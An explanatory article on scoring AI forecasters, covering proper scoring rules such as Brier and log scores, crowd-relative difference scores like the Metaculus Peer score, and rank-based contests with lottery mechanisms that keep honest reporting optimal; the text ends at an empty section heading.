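# Relative and absolute scoring of AI forecasters in training and evaluation

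## What are absolute and relative scores for a forecast?

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools, that outputs probabilities for future events. Once an event happens or its deadline passes, the forecast can receive an absolute or a relative score. An absolute score depends only on the forecast and the outcome. A relative score also depends on other forecasts, which may come from a crowd, a market or rival forecasters. Developers use both kinds to train and compare AI forecasters, and the choice affects which forecasts a forecaster should give to score well.

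A forecast starts with a yes-or-no question and a fixed rule for settling it. An example in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), with a forecast date of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The second quarter was already over, but the Office for National Statistics did not publish its estimate until 13 August. An AI forecaster searches for evidence from before 1 July, weighs it and returns a number between 0 and 1. The August release settles the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

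Models are trained on the same kind of question. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses one about whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026. The model receives news up to 15 January, and the answer comes from later news. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training such systems, the prompt contains the question, the resolution criteria, the forecast date and a warning about the score: "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you."

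### Scores that make honesty pay

That warning applies only to some scores. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a scoring system could tempt weather forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed a score that removes the temptation.

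In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Brier's original version added up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. On the modern scale, someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, and *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind a widely used benchmark of AI forecasters, treats 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast. Because lower scores are better, training uses the negative of the score as the reward.

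The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is measured in nats and is never above zero. Higher is better, though some papers, such as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), flip the sign. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. According to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

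Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if the forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. "Belief" here just means the probability the forecaster would act on, given its evidence.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². Otherwise the score is r². The expected score is therefore

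p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty left in the question, which no report can change. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p. For the log score, the expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive below p, zero at p and negative above it, so the honest report, r = p, again gives the highest expected score. The penalty for misreporting is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another (Wang and Yu, 2026, *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*).

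If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, its Brier score is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A crowd forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecaster's expected advantage of 0.04 is the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. With log scores, the forecaster expects −0.611 and the crowd gets −0.693, an advantage of about 0.08 nats.

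These expected scores are calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs. If events of this sort in fact happen half the time, the honest 70% forecast averages 0.29 and scores worse than the crowd. Under a proper score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. Even a forecaster whose 70% is exactly right will do worse than the crowd on three in ten such questions.

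Many scores that seem natural are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the true answer of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a false answer of 5% scores 0.80. Changing the scale of a proper score can also make it improper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can interpret squared probabilities. Always answering 50% scores 50 on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100. They first described the index as strictly proper and later corrected this. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points, so forecasters maximize their expected score by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. The index is harmless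 for displaying averages, since it ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores, but it would make a poor reward for single forecasts.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort forecasts into ten bins by probability and find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

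Calibration makes a bad target on its own. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasting whether each of 100 cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely candidates from unlikely ones. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but is clearly more useful. The second also gets a better average Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first (lower is better). The first forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the aim of forecasting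 as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

### Crowds and prices

A crowd forecast combines the forecasts of many people or systems. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This median beats most of the individual contributors because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often than their own forecasts. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 50 cents can be read as a probability of about 50%. Wang and colleagues' human baseline is the price just before the forecast date on Polymarket, a large prediction market.

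"The crowd" can mean different things in different studies. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), it is the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by different people, which reflects a much smaller and more local group than a busy market does.

### Difference, profit and rank

People use the phrase "beating the crowd" for at least three things, and the incentives are not the same.

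A difference score is the forecaster's proper score minus that of a reference. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) define the relative Brier score this way in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, with the aggregate forecast as the reference. In the 70%/50% example, it is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16 if the event happens and 0.49 − 0.25 = +0.24 if it does not, for an expected −0.04 (lower is still better). The Metaculus Peer score does the same with log scores. It is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and each of the others', so the Peer scores on a question sum to zero. If everyone else says 50%, a forecaster who reports 70% scores +34 if the event happens and −51 if it does not, and expects about +8 if 70% is their true belief. The forecaster usually has no control over the number being subtracted, which is the main reason to hope that honest reporting is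 still the best strategy after the subtraction.

Metaculus also publishes a Baseline score, which compares each forecast on a yes-or-no question with a fixed forecast of 50%. The score doesn't depend on other forecasters' predictions, so it is absolute.

Trading profit is what a forecaster earns by betting at the market price. If the price is 50 cents and the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, each contract it buys gains or loses 50 cents, and the forecaster expects to gain 20 cents on average. Buying ten contracts multiplies these amounts by ten. The forecaster never states a probability, so a trader who believes 55% and one who believes 95% may both buy one contract and end up with the same profit. Profit therefore depends on the size of the bet as well as the quality of the forecast.

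A forecaster's rank is their finishing place. In a contest against the crowd on this one question, the honest forecaster comes first if the event happens and second if it does not. Reporting 51% or 99% would produce the same places, which suggests why prizes for rank can lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. A reward is rank-based only if the margin of victory doesn't affect it. Metaculus tournaments rank entrants by their total Peer score but divide the prize money in proportion to the square of that total, so the margin does affect the prizes.

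### Why compare forecasts at all

The Brier score makes honesty optimal, but like any absolute score it depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Someone who knows only the exact base rate b of a type of event expects a Brier score of b(1 − b): 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and looks better. Subtracting the crowd's score on each question removes much of the variation in difficulty, which is why *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* does so.

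Difficulty matters most when forecasters answer different questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations. Live benchmarks can rarely meet this condition, because a model released in the autumn cannot forecast events from the previous spring. Forecasters who can choose their questions can also improve their average Brier score by avoiding hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p, even when it knows that probability exactly. For instance, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip the 70% question above, because an honest and correct answer would score 0.21 on average.

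To handle unequal question sets, ForecastBench moved from raw Brier scores to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, as *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula as the Brier score on a question, minus an estimate of that question's difficulty, plus an average difficulty. For questions drawn from markets, ForecastBench uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty estimate, so the adjusted score is a difference score plus a constant.

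Another reason, which may be the most pressing for AI forecasters with search tools, is that a copied price already scores well. Sempere and Lawsen, who was then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer who entered the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within months under the points system of the time. To prevent this, Metaculus now hides the crowd forecast during the opening period of many tournament questions. A language model can find a price with one search, so Paleka and colleagues propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's edge over the crowd, and even give the system the price. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that the leaderboard should show the score that an unchanged copy of the price would get.

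### Herding, contrarian distortion and extremizing

A badly chosen reward can lead a forecaster to report something other than its belief in several ways. Herding means reporting a forecast closer to the crowd's than one's own belief is, and in the extreme case, copying the crowd's forecast. Contrarian distortion means reporting a forecast further from the crowd's than one's belief is. Extremizing means reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one's belief, regardless of the crowd's forecast. For the forecaster that believes 70% while the crowd says 50%, the expected absolute scores are as follows.

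| Report | Relation to belief and crowd | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Copy of the crowd | 0.25 | −0.693 |
| 60% | Herding | 0.22 | −0.632 |
| 70% | Honest | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 80% | Contrarian and extremizing | 0.22 | −0.639 |
| 90% | Contrarian and extremizing | 0.25 | −0.765 |

Reporting a probability ten points away from one's true belief worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, so even a modest reward for agreeing with the crowd, or for standing out from it, could outweigh the loss. The Brier score penalizes exaggerating to 90% exactly as much as copying the crowd, while the log score penalizes the exaggeration clearly more.

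Contrarian distortion and extremizing are the same in the table only because the crowd's forecast is 50%. If the crowd's forecast were 90% and the belief were still 70%, a report of 80% would be both herding and extremizing, and a report of 60% would be contrarian but less extreme than the belief.

All of these terms concern the gap between what a forecaster reports and what it believes, so the behavior they describe is hard to detect from outside. If a forecaster with an estimate of 70% sees a price of 50%, concludes that the traders know something and lowers its own estimate to 60%, it is not herding when it reports 60%. Dominus quotes a human forecaster on ForecastBench who wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right"; without that note, nobody could tell whether the forecaster agreed with the price or just copied it.

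## Does subtracting the crowd's score change what a forecaster should report?

No, as long as the forecaster's own report cannot affect the crowd's score. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r. Let S(r, X) be its proper score for the outcome X, with higher scores better, and let C(X) be the crowd's score. The expected difference score is

E[S(r, X) − C(X)] = E[S(r, X)] − E[C(X)].

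The report appears only in the first term, so the report that maximizes the first term also maximizes the difference. Because S is proper, that report is p. The crowd's score can still vary with the outcome, but the forecaster's report doesn't change it. Gneiting and Raftery state the general rule that adding a function of the outcome to a proper score leaves it proper.

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed a payment scheme in which each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others. The payments sum to zero, so an organizer can run the scheme without a budget or add a fixed subsidy. Johnstone (2007), in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, calls the scheme self-financing for this reason.

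Kilgour and Gerchak treated the rivals' reports as fixed. Real rivals know things, so their reports tend to be higher for events that go on to happen. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) extended the result to rivals whose reports correlate with the outcome in any way. The proof barely changes, because the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations even when the two are correlated. The result holds even if a forecaster believes that its rival is never wrong. If it gives the event a 70% chance, it expects to lose to the rival by 0.21 Brier points with an honest report and by 0.25 with a report of 90%.

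Subtraction is also nearly the only scheme of its kind. Witkowski and colleagues restate a 2008 theorem by Lambert and others about smooth payment rules that treat all forecasters alike, pay out a fixed total, and make honesty the single best report when the other forecasters' reports are fixed. If a forecaster who raises its own expected payment by changing its report also never raises anyone else's, the rule must pay each forecaster an equal share of the total, plus its own proper score, minus the average of the others' scores.

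### What the margin rewards

Call the crowd's Brier score minus the forecaster's the margin, so that a positive margin means the forecaster did better. If the crowd says q, the expected margin is

(q − p)² − (r − p)².

For the forecaster that believes 70% while the crowd says 50%, this gives:

| Report | Margin if the event happens | Margin if it does not | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
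| 60% | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.03 |
| 70% | +0.16 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| 80% | +0.21 | −0.39 | +0.03 |
| 90% | +0.24 | −0.56 | 0 |

Reporting 90% produces the biggest win when the event happens, but the larger loss in the other 30% of cases cancels it exactly.

An honest forecaster with belief p expects to beat a crowd forecast of q by (p − q)², the square of their disagreement. If the crowd's forecast is 50%, the expected margin is 0.01 for a belief of 60%, 0.04 for 70% and 0.16 for 90%. The forecaster can't raise its expected margin by exaggerating its report, because a larger margin requires a belief further from the crowd's forecast, and it needs evidence to change its belief.

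The margin gives a forecaster no extra reason to research a question it has to answer anyway. Suppose the forecaster starts at the crowd's 50% and expects a day's research to move its forecast to 70% or 30%, with equal chances. The research improves its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21 and raises its expected margin by the same amount, from 0 to 0.04.

Subtracting the crowd's score changes the incentives when the forecaster chooses its questions. If the crowd correctly gives an event a 98% chance, a forecaster that copies it gets an excellent expected Brier score of about 0.02 but a margin of zero. An absolute score therefore makes that question attractive, but a forecaster scored on its margin should spend its effort on questions where it has some reason to think the crowd is mistaken.

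Even so, the margin does not measure how much a forecaster adds to what others know. Vitali and Pinson (2025), in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*, build a forecast market on competitive scoring rules and accept that these rules reward accuracy rather than contribution to the combined forecast. If two forecasters read the same document and both move from 50% to 70%, both receive the full margin over the market, although the second forecast adds no information to the first.

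All of this assumes that the forecaster maximizes its expected score. A risk-averse forecaster might not report honestly under either kind of score, and subtracting the crowd's score changes which report is safe. Under the Brier score the safe report is 50%, which earns the same score whatever happens, while under a difference score it is the crowd's own forecast, which always earns a margin of zero. A risk-averse forecaster therefore has a reason to move its report toward the crowd's under a difference score, even though the score is proper.

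### The Peer score

Metaculus applies the Kilgour–Gerchak idea to log scores. If p is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the N other forecasters gave to it, then

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ) = 100 × (ln p − ln GM),

where GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities (the Nth root of their product). In practice the score is also an average over the time that the question is open.

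Suppose three other forecasters report 50%, 60% and 80%. The geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome is 0.621 if the event happens and 0.342 if it does not. These add up to less than 1, as they do whenever the others disagree, so a forecaster who knows their reports can say 64.5% and collect a Peer score of +3.7 whatever happens. The score is still proper, and a forecaster who believes 70% does better in expectation by reporting 70%, which yields +4.4. But a forecaster with no view of its own can earn points by blending other people's forecasts, because the Peer score compares it with the average individual and not with the crowd's combined forecast.

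Metaculus's Peer score and its older Relative score give forecasters the same incentive when they choose what to report, but they differ in how worthwhile taking part looks. The Relative score was log₂ p − log₂ m, where m is the median of the other predictions. Most forecasters had negative scores because the community median is very hard to beat. Metaculus reports that many found this demoralizing and that it discouraged people from entering tournaments. The Peer score averages zero by construction. It also doesn't depend on how the site calculates its crowd forecast, so Metaculus can improve that method without changing anyone's score.

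### Ranking by margin over the market

If subtracting the market's score leaves the best report unchanged, one might still hope that it changes the leaderboard by demoting forecasters who copy the price. It does not when everyone answers the same questions. Let A be the market's average Brier score on those questions. Then each forecaster's average margin is

average margin = A − its own average Brier score.

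The crowd's score, A, is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by margin gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, lowest first. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and checks it on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026; the two rankings were identical in every round. A leaderboard of margins is useful for showing how much better or worse than the market price each forecaster scored, but it cannot distinguish an independent forecaster from one who copies the price well. That requires a measure of what a forecast adds to the price.

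When forecasters answer different questions, ranking them by Brier score and ranking them by margin over the market can give different orders. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.22 on questions where the market averages 0.24, and another averages 0.09 where the market averages 0.08. The first has the worse Brier score but the better margin. The margin uses the market's score as an estimate of how hard each set of questions was.

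Another way to estimate difficulty is to fit a statistical model to everyone's scores at once, with one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty. Subtracting the market's score before fitting this model doesn't change the skill estimates, because the market's score on a question is the same for everyone and the model absorbs it into that question's difficulty. Vaticinus Research proves that the difficulty-adjusted ranking by margin is the same as the difficulty-adjusted ranking by Brier score.

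For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's score on its tournament leaderboard and the fitted model on its leaderboard of baseline models, according to Dominus. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that the adjustment doesn't affect whether a score is proper. This follows from the earlier argument if the forecaster cannot influence the difficulty estimate.

ForecastBench relies on these estimates of question difficulty to compare AI systems with superforecasters, a title that the Good Judgment Project gave to the top 2% of entrants in its geopolitical forecasting tournament. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems now answer different ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head". That's a fair description, and any error in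 the estimates becomes an error in the measured gap between humans and AI systems.

### When honest reporting stops being optimal

**Dividing by the crowd's score.** Meteorologists often report a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 − B/B_ref, where B is the forecaster's score and B_ref is the score of a reference forecast. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the reference gets 0. Like the margin, the skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

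The trouble is that the crowd's score depends on the outcome. Suppose the crowd says 80%. Its Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so division multiplies the forecaster's squared error by 25 in the first case and by about 1.6 in the second. Errors matter far more when the crowd turns out to be right. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a skill score of −0.80 from an honest report, but its best report is 97%, from which it expects +0.54. Even a forecaster who agrees with the crowd's 80% should report 98%. (With a crowd forecast of 50% there is no distortion, because the crowd scores 0.25 either way.)

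*Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1973) found that a skill score calculated separately for each forecast can encourage a lot of hedging, which means reporting anything other than one's belief. A skill score calculated for a whole collection of forecasts encourages only a little hedging, and it is approximately proper for collections of 100 or more. In the example above, if the question is one of 100 and the crowd averages 0.16 on the other 99, the best report for a belief of 70% falls from 97% to about 71%. Taking one ratio of the two totals is therefore nearly harmless on a large benchmark, but averaging the ratios question by question would be a serious mistake.

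A ratio can also be exactly proper if its denominator is constant. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson) gives the example of a reference score based on a long-run base rate from separate data. If the base rate comes from the same events being scored, the denominator varies with the outcomes and the score is no longer proper.

An organizer with a fixed pot might pay each forecaster its share of the total score. Witkowski and colleagues show that this can reward dishonest reports, using a score of 1 minus the squared error. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and knows that its only rival will report 100%. If the event does not happen, the rival scores zero and the forecaster takes the whole pot with any report below 100%. Its report therefore affects its payment only if the event happens, which gives it a reason to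 report more than 50%. An honest report earns an expected 71% of the pot, while a report of 80% earns 74%. Subtracting the rival's score, as Kilgour and Gerchak do, avoids this problem.

Adding a forecaster's own score to the average it is compared with doesn't change what it should report, because this only shrinks its difference score by a fixed factor. But adding its own forecast to the crowd forecast produces herding, because reporting its full belief improves the forecast it has to beat. Suppose the reference is the mean of four forecasts, and the other three are all 50%. If the fourth forecaster believes 70% and reports it, the mean is 55% and its expected margin is 0.0225. If it reports 66% instead, the mean is 54% and its expected margin rises to 0.024. In general, if a forecaster believes p, its forecast has weight w in the crowd, and the others average q, its best report is (p +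 wq)/(1 + w). The distortion is small in a large crowd, and leaving the forecaster out of its own reference removes it.

Even if the crowd's score leaves out a forecaster's own forecast, subtracting that score can change the forecaster's incentives when others can see its forecast and react. Under the Peer score, a forecaster loses points whenever it shares evidence that makes its rivals more accurate. Its best final report may still be honest, but it has a reason to report late and withhold its evidence. Automated market makers that pay traders for improving the price also subtract a reference score, and the order in which traders act matters there too.

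A scoring rule can reward dishonest forecasts if the weight on each forecast depends on the outcome. Metaculus gives the example of someone forecasting whether they will lose their job this year. They see a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if they survive, a 5% chance at the end of the year, so their honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the site averaged scores only over the time until the question resolved, a firing this week would make this week's forecast count for the entire score. Forecasting 99% this week would then earn +68 on average, compared with +36 for the honest forecast. Metaculus therefore keeps the weights fixed by averaging over the whole period until the scheduled closing date, with a score of zero for any time after the question resolves. Under this rule, the honest forecast earns +56 on average and forecasting 99% this week earns +48. The example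 uses the Baseline score, but a difference score would have the same problem.

Researchers sometimes introduce outcome-dependent weights when they adjust for difficulty. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on each question and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores. This is reasonable for a study of old forecasts, because the forecasters didn't know about the adjustment, but it would be improper as a reward. If a large crowd splits evenly between 70%, 80% and 90%, the standard deviation is about four times smaller when the event happens than when it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes 70% should report about 90%.

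When forecasters can choose which questions to answer, subtracting the crowd's score removes the reward for picking easy questions but creates a new reason to be selective. A forecaster with an average margin of 0.04 over the crowd lowers that average by answering any question on which it disagrees with the crowd by less than 20 points. To keep its average up, it should skip those questions, even though it expects to beat the crowd on every one of them. Its forecasts on the questions it answers remain honest, but it doesn't report its smaller corrections to the crowd's forecasts.

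Rewarding the total margin, with zero for unanswered questions, fixes this. Any sincere disagreement with the crowd then adds to the expected total, and Metaculus uses such a total in its tournaments. But totals favor people with time to answer everything, so Metaculus wanted an average for its Peer Accuracy leaderboard, which is meant for people who concentrate on fewer questions. In its first attempt, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. The final version adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until each forecaster has at least 40. This removes most of the effect of luck, but Metaculus acknowledges that an average can still discourage strategic users from answering some questions.

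## What happens when only the top-ranked forecasters are rewarded?

Many forecasting contests rank entrants by a proper score and reward only those at the top. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters this way, and Netflix offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films. An entrant in such a contest wants the best chance of finishing near the top, not the highest expected score, and can often improve that chance by misreporting its beliefs.

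Witkowski and colleagues give an example with one question, two forecasters and a prize for the better score. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance and the other believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which it thinks has a 20% chance. If it instead reports anything above 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks has an 80% chance. Reporting 95% would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 but quadruple its chance of winning.

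When two forecasters compete on a single question, the prize goes to the one whose report is closer to the outcome, however small the margin. A forecaster's chance of winning therefore depends only on whether their report is above or below their rival's. Against a rival who reports 90%, even a forecaster who believes 55% should report 91%. If both forecasters reason this way and a coin flip settles ties, both report 100%, so nobody can tell from the reports which of them believed 80%.

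Adding a third forecaster can leave an honest one with no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, using an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it does not, so Alice cannot win even though her forecast is exactly right. She would win half the time if she reported 0% or 100% instead.

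Rewarding only the top-ranked forecaster can encourage misreporting however many questions are asked, as Witkowski and colleagues show with examples like this one. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 90% on every question and report it. They tie, so each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them raises a single report to 95%, it wins outright whenever that event happens, which is 90% of the time.

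*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want both a good score and a better score than their rival's should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters then look overconfident to anyone who takes their reports at face value, but a reader who understands the incentives can correct for the exaggeration and recover calibrated probabilities. Overconfidence measured in a rank-based contest may therefore come from the prize rather than from poor judgment.

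### The basketball contest

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, runs a yearly contest to forecast the US college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams. According to adamwlev's *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, Kaggle averaged the log score over the 63 games that counted but paid prizes by rank, with $10,000 for first place and $6,000 for second. The log score is proper, so entrants maximize their expected score by reporting their true probabilities, but the rank-based prizes undid that incentive. After finishing 79th of 341 teams in 2015, Arfa (2015) listed "Gamble more" among the lessons, meaning that entrants should adjust a few predictions by hand. Most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this.

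Andrew Landgraf gambled more systematically. He won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors by forecasting their entries as well as the games, as his employer, Battelle, describes in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. He built one model of each team's chance of winning each game and another, trained on 2015 data, of what his rivals would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times and searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five and win a prize. In an interview quoted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), he estimated that submitting his honest probabilities would have given him a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, compared with 25% for what he submitted. The 25% is for two entries, which the rules allowed, so some of the gain may come from entering twice.

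Landgraf's victory is weak evidence that the method works, because luck matters so much in this contest. The 2014 winners estimated that their chance of having the best entry may have been below 2%, according to Science News' *NCAA tournament puts prediction strategies to the test*. Landgraf's account is better evidence about incentives. A skilled statistician looked for the best way to win a contest with a proper score and found that it was to submit something other than his honest probabilities. He also spent effort on modelling his rivals that he could have spent on modelling the games. The contest is still running and had 3,485 entries in 2026, according to LaRock's *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026).

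### A lottery that rewards honesty

A different ranking formula cannot solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest, where the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, can guarantee that an honest report is always the single best one.

The proof counts the ways a report can win. With one yes-or-no question and the rivals' reports fixed, any given report must win never, always, only if the event happens, or only if it does not. There are four possibilities but infinitely many probabilities to report, so two different reports, say 62% and 71%, must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes 62% then has the same chance of winning by reporting 71%. With m questions there are 2^(2^m) possibilities, which is still finite, so the argument still holds. The theorem allows contests in which honesty does no harm. For instance, if the organizer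 always gave the prize to the same person, nobody would have a reason either to lie or to be honest.

The way out is to use chance. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of n forecasters wins the prize with probability

f = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score can be 1 minus the squared error, or any other strictly proper score that stays between 0 and 1. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which the organizer adjusts by that forecaster's difference score. These adjustments sum to zero, so the chances still add up to 1. The log score is unsuitable because it has no lower limit and could produce a negative chance of winning.

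A forecaster's chance of winning is now a proper score plus terms that its own report cannot change, so it is most likely to win by reporting what it truly believes. For the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90%, the two kinds of contest compare as follows.

| Report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
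| 91% | 80% | 49.9% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Because the prize is all or nothing, a forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter. Even a very cautious forecaster prefers a 50.5% chance of the prize to a 49.4% chance.

But ELF gives the better forecaster only a slight edge. If the true probability is 80%, the forecaster who says so wins just 50.5% of the time. For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues consider smooth rules that treat both forecasters alike and always favor the more accurate one. They show that any such rule that ever gives the more accurate forecaster a better chance than ELF does must sometimes fail to reward honesty.

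With many questions, the organizer can average each forecaster's chance of winning across all of them and use those averages to draw one winner. Honest reporting remains optimal even when the events are related, but adding questions doesn't remove the luck of the draw. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a long series of coin flips on which one forecaster always reports 50% and another always reports 100%. The second forecaster still wins 37.5% of the time, however many flips there are.

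A better version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. But honesty is certain to be optimal only under an extra assumption, that learning about one question would not change a forecaster's view of the others. This assumption is doubtful for, say, questions about the same election.

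I-ELF also needs many questions. Frongillo and colleagues consider one perfect forecaster and n − 1 others who are always completely wrong. The perfect forecaster wins each question's lottery with probability 2/n, and each of the others with probability just under 1/n. With 100 forecasters and 100 questions, the perfect one expects to win two lotteries, but at least one of the other 99 will probably win four or more.

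In general, I-ELF needs a number of questions proportional to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Picking the forecaster with the highest score needs a number proportional to log n, if everyone is honest. Suppose the organizer wants a 95% chance that the winner's true accuracy (1 minus its average squared distance from the true probabilities) is within 0.1 of the best among 100 forecasters. Frongillo and colleagues' formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 questions for the highest score and about 440,000 for I-ELF. Fewer questions may be enough in practice, but few contests have as many as 1,500.

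Frongillo and colleagues recover most of this loss by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. They choose the winner at random, with each forecaster's probability of winning proportional to e^(η × total score). If η is small, no single report changes anyone's chances sharply, and a forecaster whose report is more than 4η from their belief would have done better with a different report, whatever the others do. For the accuracy target above, they set η at 0.0025, which keeps sensible forecasters' reports within one percentage point of their beliefs. The number of questions needed again grows only with log n, although the guarantee for 100 forecasters still requires about 166,000 questions. Organizers who can divide the prize money don't need these lotteries, because they can pay difference scores directly.

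### Why a clear leader moves toward the others

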